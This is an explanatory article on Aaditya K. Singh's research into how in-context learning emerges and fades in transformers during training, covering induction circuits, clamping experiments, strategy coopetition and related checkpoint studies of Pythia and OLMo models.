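# Aaditya K. Singh on training dynamics and emergent capabilities

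## What is Singh's view, and what background does it need?

Aaditya K. Singh is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks change during training. His main subject is in-context learning (ICL), the ability of a language model to pick up a new task from examples in its input, with no change to the model's weights. He argues that such an ability can appear partway through training and then fade, even while the network keeps getting better at the task it trains on. If so, someone who studies only the finished network can miss an ability that came and went, and will struggle to explain why other abilities stayed. His doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), is the fullest statement of this view in his own name, though the experiments behind it are joint work.

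### Singh and the papers

Singh wrote the thesis, dated 24 August 2025, at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. His supervisors were Andrew Saxe and Felix Hill of Google DeepMind. Hill died in December 2024, and Singh dedicated the thesis to him. Singh's personal page lists earlier degrees in computer science and neuroscience from MIT. His methods draw on the neuroscience, and one borrows from optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on and off with light. During the doctorate he interned on Google DeepMind's Grounded Language Agents team and at Meta, where he worked on mathematical training data, scaling laws and evaluations for the Llama 3 language models. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a later conference paper on a related question by Confavreux, Singh and colleagues,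 still lists him at the Gatsby Unit.

The thesis includes declarations of who did what on each paper. Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind led the first, a 2022 study of which properties of training data bring about ICL, and Singh helped with ideas, experiments and writing. Chan and Singh together led *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which reported that ICL can fade. Singh made the original observation, according to the declaration. Singh alone led the two papers on mechanism, with Chan and Saxe supervising: a 2024 study of how the circuit behind ICL forms, and *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). The thesis also draws on a position paper about the varieties of ICL, which Andrew Lampinen led with discussion and feedback from Singh.

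### Two ways to get an answer right

Most of the networks in this work are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its prediction depends on the tokens and on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training.

In-weights learning (IWL) is when a model learns information during training and stores it in its weights. For example, a good model continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris", even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer, because it learned the association in training.

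Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, with "bar" after each favourable one and "foo" after each hostile one, and ends with an unlabelled review. General knowledge of English doesn't link "bar" to praise, so the model can label the last review reliably only by using the examples in the prompt. This use of the prompt is called in-context learning (ICL). Singh compares knowledge from training and ICL to the two ways a reader of his thesis understands its words. The reader knows most of them from years of reading, but takes the meaning of an unusual one, such as "coopetition", from the definition on the page.

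Many prompts can be answered using either strategy. If the reviews had been labeled "positive" and "negative", a model could have reached the same answer by following the examples or by using what it had already stored about those words, so a correct answer would not show which strategy it used. To find out, an experimenter has to build inputs on which the two strategies give different answers. Even then, the strategies are not completely separate, because ICL can itself use information in the weights, as Singh and colleagues noted in 2023.

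### Loss, checkpoints and overtraining

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the loss on that prediction is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A passage of L tokens provides L − 1 predictions, one for every token after the first. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

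The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the right token. Two networks that reach the same probabilities, one by in-context learning and the other by in-weights learning, have the same loss. The loss can therefore fall smoothly even while a network changes strategy.

Developers usually save copies of a network's weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and a researcher can run and test it like a finished model. A series of checkpoints saved at known points provides a record of the network's training dynamics, meaning how its weights, internal mechanisms and behaviour change over time.

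In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the balance between model size and amount of data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Developers often deliberately train a small model on much more data than this balance calls for, to get a model that is good for its size and cheap to run. This practice is called overtraining. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it assumes an ability that depends on in-context learning (ICL), once it has emerged, will persist through further training as long as the loss keeps falling. Their experiments on small transformers gave counterexamples, and they called the general assumption false.

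### The induction circuit

Much of the argument about ICL depends on one mechanism, the induction circuit. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced much of the ICL in transformers to this circuit. It consists of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the sequence to another.

Every position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as a description of the token at that position, and each layer of the network adds to it. From the stream at the current position an attention head computes a vector called the query, q. From the stream at each available position j (the current one and those before it) the head computes a key, k_j, and a value, v_j. It then compares the query with every key and turns the results into attention weights that sum to one:

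a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is a scaling constant that depends on the size of the vectors. The head averages the values using the weights a_j, transforms the result, and adds it to the current position. A head "attends" to a position when that position gets most of the weight. The query and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, and the values determine what gets copied.

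Singh explains the circuit with the sequence A 0 B 1 A. The letters are items and the digits are their labels, so the correct next token is 0, the label that followed A the first time. An attention head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information from it. After this layer, the position that holds 0 also encodes that A came before it.

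| Position | Token | Preceding token, as copied by the first layer | Match with the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | 0 | A | yes |
| 3 | B | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1 | B | no |
| 5 | A | 1 | this position supplies the query |

The second layer contains the induction head itself. At position 5, the head forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the information that the first layer copied, so the query matches position 2, whose preceding token was A. The value at position 2 comes from the token there, 0, which the head copies forward as its output.

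If the sequence changes to A 1 B 0 A, the same weights output 1. The circuit stores only a procedure for finding an earlier A and repeating what followed it, not a fact about A. This makes it a form of ICL. It needs two layers because the second head can search for "the position after an A" only if the first head has already marked that position.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction circuits form in a phase change, a sudden drop in loss after a plateau, and that the ability to learn in context appears at about the same time. Singh adds that neither of the circuit's two heads is presumably much use without the other, which raises the question of how training builds both. That question cannot be answered from a diagram of the completed circuit, which is one of the simplest reasons for watching the network as it learns.

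### What Singh means by "emergent"

Singh calls ICL emergent because training did not explicitly require it. In 2016, Adam Santoro and colleagues had designed training that did require a similar ability. They trained networks on sequences of images and reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so memorising a label was useless and the network had to read the labels off the current input. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model in which Tom Brown and colleagues reported ICL in 2020, was not trained this way. It developed the ability while being trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text.

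Saying that training "did not require" ICL is a weaker claim than saying it "did not reward" ICL. Natural text is bursty, meaning that a rare name that appears once in a document is likely to appear again nearby. A model that can look back at the first mention will predict the second one better, so ICL can lower the loss on such data. ICL is still emergent in Singh's sense because a model could also lower the loss in other ways, and nobody designed the data to rule those out.

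Many researchers call an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it. Singh's definition does not mention size, so even a two-layer transformer can have an emergent ability. Whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger therefore does not affect whether in-context learning (ICL) counts as emergent in his sense.

### The case for studying networks as they learn

Near the end of the thesis, Singh writes that most analysis looks at "end networks, or at best, static checkpoints from training", and that this may miss important interactions. He counts the 2022 paper, which he co-authored, as an example. That team trained transformers for a fixed time on data with different properties. Some networks relied on IWL, some relied on ICL, and others used ICL for a while before switching to IWL. The results seemed to show that the data determine which strategy a network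 ends up using.

The same results also fit another explanation. Perhaps every network tends to pass through ICL and then leave it, and the data only affect how fast this happens. ICL would then never appear in networks where IWL forms quickly, and would look permanent where IWL forms slowly, because the experiment ends before ICL has faded. Inspecting the networks at the stopping point, however carefully, cannot distinguish the two explanations, but training for longer can. When Singh, Chan and their co-authors did so, the results favoured the second explanation across a range of settings.

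Even a dense series of checkpoints would show only when ICL rises and falls, not what would have happened if some part of the network had formed earlier or not at all. Singh draws a parallel with older interpretability research, in which people looked for internal activity that correlated with a network's behaviour and sometimes drew conclusions that later interventions overturned. He proposes intervening during training with a method he calls clamping, which holds chosen activations or weights fixed to see how the rest of the network then learns. He still uses checkpoints constantly, but he objects to treating each one as a static snapshot.

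Singh also gives a broader warning in the thesis's Impact statement. As developers scale models further, he writes, "desirable abilities they currently possess are not guaranteed to persist". Scaling can mean a larger model or longer training, and he presents his evidence as bearing on longer training. Read literally, the warning is modest, because one clear counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee, and there is one in small transformers. That doesn't settle whether a large language model would lose ICL in the same way, and in 2023 Singh and colleagues named the lack of experiments on such models as perhaps their most significant limitation. They advised tracking suitable tests of ability throughout training, because developers could miss a gradual loss, and deciding case by case whether to stop before the computing budget runs out.

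On AI safety, Singh hopes that understanding these dynamics will help the field see how abilities may emerge or disappear in larger future systems. The idea is partly sound, because a safety test describes the checkpoint that the testers ran, and further training produces a different network. But the thesis experiments study ICL, mostly on simple labelling tasks, so applying their findings to dangerous abilities is an extrapolation.

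The 2025 paper on strategy coopetition closes with four general lessons, which Singh repeats in the thesis. Singh and colleagues offer them to anyone who wants to understand how models behave:

1. Models often learn surprising strategies, even for simple tasks.
2. A strategy may change later in training even if it looks stable now.
3. Strategies that dominate late in training can affect how earlier ones develop.
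4. Rival strategies can help each other form as well as compete.

The second lesson is the thesis's main claim in its most general form. The third is called "backwards hysteresis". Hysteresis is the dependence of a system on its past, but here a later strategy seems to influence an earlier one. This is possible because the strategy that will eventually dominate is already forming slowly while the earlier one dominates, and the two use some of the same parts.

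## Can a model lose an ability while its training loss keeps falling?

Small transformers can lose an ability while their training loss keeps falling. Singh and colleagues showed this in 2023 by rerunning a 2022 experiment for up to a hundred times as long.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which features of training data lead to ICL. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each. They treated each character as a class and labeled it with a number. ICL emerged when the data were bursty, meaning that the same class appeared several times in a sequence, and also contained many rare classes. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not develop ICL on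 the same data.

In that study, the networks that moved from ICL to IWL had trained on data that encouraged ICL only weakly. On the burstiest data, ICL showed no sign of fading when training ended at about 500,000 steps.

### Training for longer

Singh and colleagues started from the settings that had favoured ICL most. Their standard network had 12 layers, and they trained it on 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each. Each input consisted of eight image-label pairs followed by one more image, the query, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the pairs came from the query's class and three from a second class, so that the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. There were about 10²⁷ possible sequences, so the network almost never received the same one twice. The team ran each setting from two random starting points. Most runs lasted up to 50 million steps, but the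 team stopped some early once the decline was clear.

Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could answer by matching the query to an earlier image (ICL) or by memorising each class's label (IWL). The team needed other sequences to see which strategy it used. In the examples below, letters stand for images of a class.

| Sequence | Example | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
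|---|---|---|---|
| Training | M 31, K 52, P 6, K 52, M 31, M 31, R 9, K 52, K ? | 52 | 52 |
| ICL test | M 1, K 0, K 0, M 1, M 1, K 0, M 1, K 0, K ? | 0 | 52 |
| IWL test | P 6, R 9, M 31, S 14, T 40, V 3, W 27, Z 18, K ? | no match | 52 |
| Flipped-label test | M 52, K 31, K 31, M 52, M 52, K 31, M 52, K 31, K ? | 31 | 52 |

The ICL test gives two classes the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence. The weights associate K with 52, so the network has to get K's label for this sequence from the context. The team compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so chance is 50%. A network that copied a label from the context without matching the images would also score 50%. In the IWL test, the query's class is missing from the context, so the network has to produce the label from its weights, and chance is 1 in 1,600.

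Accuracy on the ICL test rose well above 50%, peaked after the point where the 2022 runs had ended, and then declined until the ability was gone. Accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling. The network already labelled every training sequence correctly, but the loss could still fall as the network gave the correct labels a higher probability. In the 2022 runs where ICL faded, some training sequences contained no match for the query, so the network needed IWL to solve them. In the 2023 runs, ICL faded even though it was enough to solve every training sequence.

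Accuracy on the IWL test probably rose slowly because the correct label was always in the context during training but never on this test. In some shorter runs, the team put the correct label back, next to the wrong image, and accuracy started to rise sooner. In 2025 Singh and colleagues identified the replacement strategy as context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network picks the label in the input that its weights associate with the query.

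### What speeds up or delays the decline

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data. Depth had no consistent effect on ICL. An 18-layer network reached a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one, and ICL faded at a similar rate at every depth, so adding layers is unlikely to prevent the fading.

Adding classes and adding drawings per class both raised the peak, but more classes made the decline gentler, while more drawings per class made it steeper. To compare the two directly, the team split 256,000 image-label pairs into either 12,800 classes of 20 or 1,600 classes of 160. The version with more classes had the higher peak and the slower decline, perhaps because each class appeared less often.

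Word frequencies in natural language are also skewed, with a few words very common and most rare. A Zipfian distribution imitates this by giving the class of rank x a probability proportional to x^−α. The tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the most common one when α is 1, and a hundredth as often when α is 2. An exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak in ICL and made the later decline shallow, so stopping training at the right moment gave a network with both ICL and IWL. With an exponent of 2, ICL never emerged.

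ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider networks, which have more numbers in the vector at each position. To test whether width itself strengthens ICL, the team trained networks on data that only ICL could solve, and found no consistent benefit from width. Width did help on data that only IWL could solve. They inferred that a wider network preserves ICL by easing the competition for space between the two strategies.

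In one set of experiments closer to language, the team replaced the images with token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word pieces, from Meta's LLaMA models. They grouped these into 3,200 classes of five and built eight datasets. ICL peaked lower and faded sooner than with images. It never appeared from one random starting point, but it later faded wherever it did appear. This extends the result to a new kind of input, though the networks were still small and the task was still labelling.

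The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. At moderate strengths, it prevented the decline for as long as the team trained. Above a coefficient of 0.0001, the decline returned and IWL did not develop. Even the successful settings left little or no IWL, which makes the remedy less appealing for a language model that also needs stored knowledge. Penalizing only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, also reduced the decline, but penalizing only the attention layers did not.

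### What a single checkpoint can hide

In one of these long runs, the network learns in context for millions of steps but fails the ICL test at the final checkpoint. A researcher who had only that checkpoint would naturally but wrongly conclude that this network, trained on this data, does not learn in context.

The 2022 runs showed that a researcher with only an early checkpoint can make the opposite mistake. Training accuracy would not have revealed either mistake, because it was 100% under both strategies.

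A weak test can also hide a decline. In one shorter run with 12,800 classes, accuracy did not visibly fall on the standard ICL test, but it had already fallen on the flipped-label test, in which the network has to override labels it has memorised.

Users only interact with the deployed checkpoint, so testing it alone can show whether it is good enough, provided the test can distinguish between the strategies. Deciding when to stop training and which checkpoint to deploy requires testing earlier checkpoints too, because a single test result cannot show whether one of them was better.

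Singh and colleagues acknowledged, citing work by Ethan Perez and others, that developers typically tune their models on validation tasks that include ones requiring in-context learning (ICL). Developers would probably notice a collapse in few-shot accuracy (accuracy on prompts with a few worked examples), but they might miss a subtler change. Many few-shot benchmarks use the true labels, which a model can often supply from its weights through in-weights learning (IWL), so the score could hold steady while ICL weakened. It would therefore be useful for developers to run tests throughout training that have different answers under ICL and IWL.

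### Reproductions in other small networks

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in arithmetic. Each task was a rule of the form z = ax + by mod 29, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. The network saw up to 32 worked examples and had to infer the hidden numbers a and b. A six-layer network trained on 256 of the 841 possible rules first gained and then lost accuracy on rules it had never seen. With enough additional rules in training, the ability lasted.

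The fall did not appear in their two-layer and four-layer networks. The two-layer network never generalised to new rules at that number of training tasks, so it had no such ability to lose. The four-layer network kept a better balance between memorising and generalising. Singh and his colleagues attribute the fall to the six-layer network's excess capacity for memorising. Depth had made no difference in the Omniglot experiments, so the effect of model size probably depends on the task.

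In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park and colleagues reproduced the fading of in-context learning using sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports temporary solutions in another small setting, linear regression.

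*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), a closer replication, had a mixed result. It distinguished conditional ICL, which works with tokens that appeared in training, from structural ICL, which also works when a token's vector is random and the weights hold no information about it. On a version of the Omniglot task with learned tokens in place of images, structural ICL vanished but conditional ICL persisted, so ordinary ICL does not always fade, even in a small network. Conditional ICL may have persisted because a small share of tokens had inconsistent labels, which a network cannot handle by memorising.

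### Evidence from large language models

Singh and colleagues had not tested a large language model, but they suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language postpone the decline, which might explain why nobody had reported it. This is plausible but hard to refute, because any model that still has ICL could in principle lose it later. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a separate group, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), fine-tuned a large language model on different collections of prompts and produced similar ICL and IWL behaviour. Because they used fine-tuning, their result leaves open what happens in ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

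Other teams have since examined public checkpoints, especially from the Pythia and OLMo model families. They mostly find that ordinary in-context learning persists or grows, though they also find some narrow or temporary losses.

Anand and colleagues found the closest match to transience in the language model Pythia-1.4B. They gave it syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ...". When the terms were letters, its accuracy rose to nearly perfect over training. When they replaced X with a token the model had never seen, accuracy jumped early in training and then fell below chance. They found a similar pattern in MultiBERT, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. Early in training, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether an unknown word was used as a noun or an adjective, but by the end it did no better than chance. So language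 models trained on ordinary text can lose a form of ICL. The loss is narrow, though, because Pythia kept improving on the same syllogisms with familiar tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that a mechanism can fade while the ability it supports keeps improving. In the seven Pythia models they followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which compute a compact representation of the task shown in the examples, became prominent from about step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads and gradually changed role. Few-shot accuracy kept rising until the end of training. In the finished models, disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, particularly in larger models. Tracking only induction heads might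 therefore have led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that in-context learning was declining.

Accuracy can also hide changes in the other direction. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo-7B, Amber-7B and several other models using examples with three kinds of labels. Correct labels measured ordinary ICL. Random labels measured how well a model recognises a familiar task and uses what it already knows. Arbitrary symbols measured how well it learns the task from the examples, much as the 0/1 labels do in the Omniglot test. With correct labels, performance fluctuated but was best at the end of training. The two component abilities often moved in opposite directions and usually peaked at different times, so at least one was typically below its peak by the final checkpoint.

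ICL tends to develop late on harder tasks. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that define endings for made-up words and show three of the four possible combinations, leaving the model to supply the fourth. A model can apply the definitions or copy the ending from the most similar example. OLMo-2-7B scored above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens of training and could write the answer without a list of options only after about 3.6 trillion. Eleven of the sixteen series of checkpoints they studied never met their standard of accuracy. In OLMo-2-13B, the definitions began to influence answers more than the similar example did early in training, and then briefly lost that lead, but the main pattern is late growth.

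*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could retrieve the right label from the prompt, and the outcome was similar. OLMo-2 7B could do it by 630 billion tokens and still could at 3.9 trillion. Pythia-1.4B was at chance at all six checkpoints, so it isn't evidence either way about whether a model can lose this ability.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large swings in accuracy between nearby checkpoints while training loss and scores on common benchmarks were stable. The study tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model, on prompts where a shallow pattern conflicts with the intended task. In one test, the answers to a list of additions and subtractions run 1, 2, 3 and so on, until a final question breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these final questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0%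 after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Both answers to the arithmetic test come from the context, so those swings are not a switch from ICL to IWL. The same team's flipped-label test is a better comparison. Its examples label favourable reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", and the models alternated between following the examples and following what they had memorised. This supports Singh's warning about relying on one checkpoint. However, these models, which had trained on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of data, kept recovering the ability, whereas in the Omniglot experiments it declined without recovering.

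The swings may also affect later stages of development. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick out a strong OLMo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion, then gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 29.8% for the later one. It also did better than the final checkpoint of pre-training. The comparison covers only one model family, but the swings mattered there even for a developer who cares only about the deployed model, because that model's quality depended on which checkpoint the team started from.

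More pre-training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which is easy to confuse with transience. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more pre-training, but afterward the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The team did not see this drop in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

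Public checkpoints also differ in learning rate, which could have distorted the comparison, so Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models under controlled conditions. The same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage to models that had trained longer. Their abilities had become easier to disrupt, although the original models had not lost any. Developers could detect a decline in ICL with few-shot tests during pre-training, but to detect this problem they would have to fine-tune several checkpoints and compare the results.

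## Why does in-context learning appear and then fade?

In the Omniglot experiments, ICL appeared, solved the training task and then gave way to another strategy that solved the same task. It is not clear why ICL appears at all if another strategy eventually replaces it, or why it fades if it already works. In his thesis, Singh offers one explanation for both, which is that the two strategies share one part of the network and compete for another. He bases this on two joint papers, one on how the induction circuit forms and one on what replaces it.

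### The three parts of an induction circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the induction circuit without competition from other mechanisms. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Every sequence had two labelled drawings followed by a query from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so only ICL could solve the task. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

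The loss first plateaued while the network split its probability between the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also worked on characters and label pairs that were not in its training data, so it had learned a general procedure.

The team divided the induction circuit into three sub-circuits to explain the drop. The previous-token sub-circuit is in layer 1. The other two are parts of the induction head in layer 2. The matching sub-circuit finds the right label in the context, and the copying sub-circuit carries it to the output.

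Other researchers had already suspected that the previous-token and matching parts mattered. They had mostly assumed that copying was easy to learn.

### Why the loss drops suddenly

The network answers correctly only if all three parts work, so improving one part helps little while the other two work poorly. The team built a small mathematical model of this with three lists of numbers, a, b and c, whose product has to match a target.

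A simpler version, which is not from the paper, uses three single numbers and the loss ½(1 − abc)². Suppose that a, b and c all start at 0.01 and change continuously in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient flow). The speed at which a grows is

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

At the start, bc is 0.0001, so a barely changes, and the same is true of b and c. The product abc takes about 95 units of time to reach 0.01. It then rises to 0.9 in less than 5 more units, passing 0.5 at about time 99. A plot of the loss would show a long plateau and then a sharp drop, even though the equations stay the same throughout.

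If b and c are held at 1 from the start, a grows at a rate of 1 − a, the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve, and the product reaches 0.5 after about 0.7 units of time. If only c is held at 1, the loss plateaus briefly before falling, and the product takes about 4.6 units to reach 0.5. So a plateau followed by a drop can come from several parts that would each learn quickly and smoothly if the others were already in place.

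### Clamping and progress measures

Holding b and c at 1 is an example of clamping, a method that Singh and his colleagues modelled on optogenetics. In optogenetics, researchers switch neurons on or off to test whether they cause an animal's movement, whereas recording neurons only shows which ones are active when it moves. In clamping, the experimenter supplies a perfect version of one part of a network throughout training and observes how the rest learns.

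The team applied this to a network with one working head in layer 2, with these results:

| Parts supplied | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| none | all three | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| previous-token | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| copying | previous-token and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
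| previous-token and matching | copying | smooth exponential curve |
| previous-token and copying | matching | nearly exponential curve |

The sudden drop remained whenever two or more parts had to form together, and it disappeared or nearly disappeared when only one had to form. This is good evidence that the interaction between parts causes the drop. The evidence is less direct for the previous-token part, because the team did not train it alone with the other two supplied.

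The usual alternative is a progress measure, a quantity that a researcher calculates at each checkpoint of an ordinary training run, such as how strongly a head attends to the previous token. In the example with three numbers, a researcher tracking a would see it stay below 0.1 for about 90 units and then rise sharply. The delay occurs because a's growth depends on b and c, but the researcher could easily conclude that a is hard to learn.

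Repairing b and c at every checkpoint does not solve the problem, because the value of a still comes from a run in which b and c were poor. Likewise, when Singh and colleagues repaired the transformer's attention pattern at each checkpoint, copying still seemed to arrive in a phase change, but clamping showed that it forms smoothly. They concluded that progress measures are correlational even when they involve an intervention at each checkpoint, because that intervention does not affect how the network learns.

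Clamping requires retraining, and each iteration takes about three times as much compute as calculating a progress measure, although a clamped network may need far fewer iterations. The choice of what to fix also matters, because two networks can store the same information in different internal coordinates, so a layer taken from one may not fit another. When the team froze a fully trained layer 1 and trained layer 2 on top of it, learning was much faster if both layers came from the same random starting point. They therefore mostly fixed activations instead of weights.

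Testing the finished network could also make important heads look unimportant. Several heads in layer 2 had become induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other one made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and so could the other seven together. When the team trained networks with only one layer 2 head, every head learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads sped up learning even though the final result didn't require them.

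### What replaces ICL

For *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues returned to a task that either ICL or stored knowledge could solve. They again used two-layer networks with only attention heads. They flipped and rotated the Omniglot characters to get 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each, and each class kept the same label throughout training. Each sequence had two labelled drawings, one from the query's class, followed by the query. ICL rose and fell in these networks much as it had in the 12-layer ones.

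A version of the flipped-label test, called the Flip test, shows which strategy is in charge. Suppose that training always paired X with 24 and Y with 25. The test sequence reverses the labels, giving X = 25 and Y = 24, and then asks for the label of X. A network using ICL answers 25, as the context indicates. A network using context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) answers 24, because 24 is in the context and its weights associate 24 with X. (The example in the published paper is not actually flipped. Singh corrected it in the thesis.)

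Pure in-weights learning (IWL) would also give 24, so the team needed two more tests to distinguish it from CIWL. In the first, the context paired the correct label with a drawing from another class and had no drawing from the query's class. In the second, the correct label was missing too. By the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the first test, choosing between the two labels in the context. On the second, it scored only 0.08%, even after a run 16 times as long. Chance was about 0.008%, so the network had learned almost no pure IWL.

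Singh and colleagues therefore revised their 2023 account, in which pure IWL had replaced ICL. They did find weak pure IWL, since the network still ranked the right label above a random one 62% of the time with every attention head switched off. But blocking the pure IWL route while leaving the heads on lowered performance by only two percentage points. Pure IWL was much stronger in networks that also had feed-forward layers and trained on fewer classes and drawings.

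### How the network switches

ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards CIWL. Most of the change happened in layer 1.

During the ICL phase, some layer 1 heads attend from each label to the drawing before it. In the Flip sequence, the position that holds 25 then carries information about X, so layer 2 matches the query X to that position and copies 25. Later, the layer 1 heads at a label's position attend to the label itself. Singh and his colleagues believe these heads turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its class, though they could not verify this directly. If so, the position that holds 24 would resemble X, because training paired the two, and layer 2 would match the query to it and copy 24. Layer 2 would then be matching and copying in the same way throughout, and only its input from layer 1 would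 change.

The team checked this by swapping weights between checkpoints, and found that the switch depends on layer 1. When they put the final layer 2 into earlier checkpoints, the networks from after the initial phase change behaved almost as they had with their original layer 2. When they instead fixed layer 1 at one checkpoint and let the rest vary, behaviour stayed almost constant from then on.

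CIWL does not require two layers, since a one-layer network learned it just as well. In the two-layer network, however, layer 2 relied on layer 1. Removing layer 1's contribution to the keys in layer 2 cut accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values cut it to 59.3%. Induction circuits have similar connections, so the team suspected that the strategies shared parts.

### How CIWL helps ICL form

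If sharing helps, ICL should form more easily when CIWL is also possible. The team tested this by training a network on data that only ICL could solve, with the same 12,800 classes but labels that changed in every sequence. The network stayed on a plateau for a long time, although ICL had formed quickly on the mixed data. ICL formed rapidly when they repeated the run with layer 2 and the output weights clamped to those of a network that used CIWL by the end of training on the mixed data.

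That network had used ICL earlier in training, so its layer 2 might have kept something from that period. To rule this out, the team trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve and took its layer 2 weights at different points in training. Only weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed a new network to learn ICL. A network trained only for CIWL therefore passes through a stage when its layer 2 is useful for ICL, before that layer becomes too specialised. The experiment does not measure how much this helps ICL in ordinary training, where both strategies shape layer 2 at once.

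When Singh and colleagues switched early checkpoints of the CIWL-only network to training on the mixed data, ICL appeared for a while and then faded. It never appeared in late checkpoints, where CIWL had fully formed. They concluded that ICL emerges temporarily when it lowers the loss, lies close to the path towards CIWL, and forms faster than CIWL does. They called this combination of help and competition between the two strategies "strategy coopetition".

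They also tested and rejected two other explanations. The first was that ICL is a necessary step towards CIWL. When they blocked ICL by preventing layer 1 from attending to the previous token, CIWL still developed at about its usual pace. The second was a "lottery ticket", meaning that the random starting weights already happened to contain most of an ICL circuit. They retrained from the same starting weights but switched off the three layer 1 heads that had supported ICL in the main run. ICL arrived slightly later, using other heads, so a lucky start in those three heads cannot explain why ICL appeared. ICL also rose and fell from other random starting points.

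### A model of the competition

Singh and colleagues then extended their earlier mathematical model from one circuit to two. It has four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred lists are the targets. The symbol ⊗ forms every possible product of one entry from each list, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of the results (the simulations also adjust for the number of entries). The parts of the formula have these roles:

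- The squared term with a measures how far ICL is from complete, and the one with d does the same for CIWL. Because the formula multiplies them, getting either one right removes most of the loss.
- The lists b and c appear in both, and represent the parts of layer 2 that the strategies share. This is the cooperation.
- The lists a and d represent the two possible roles of layer 1. The last term penalises having both at once, and α sets the strength of this competition.
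- The constant μ₁ gives CIWL its long-run advantage. Perfect ICL still leaves a loss of μ₁ times the CIWL error, whereas perfect CIWL can bring the whole loss to zero once a has vanished.

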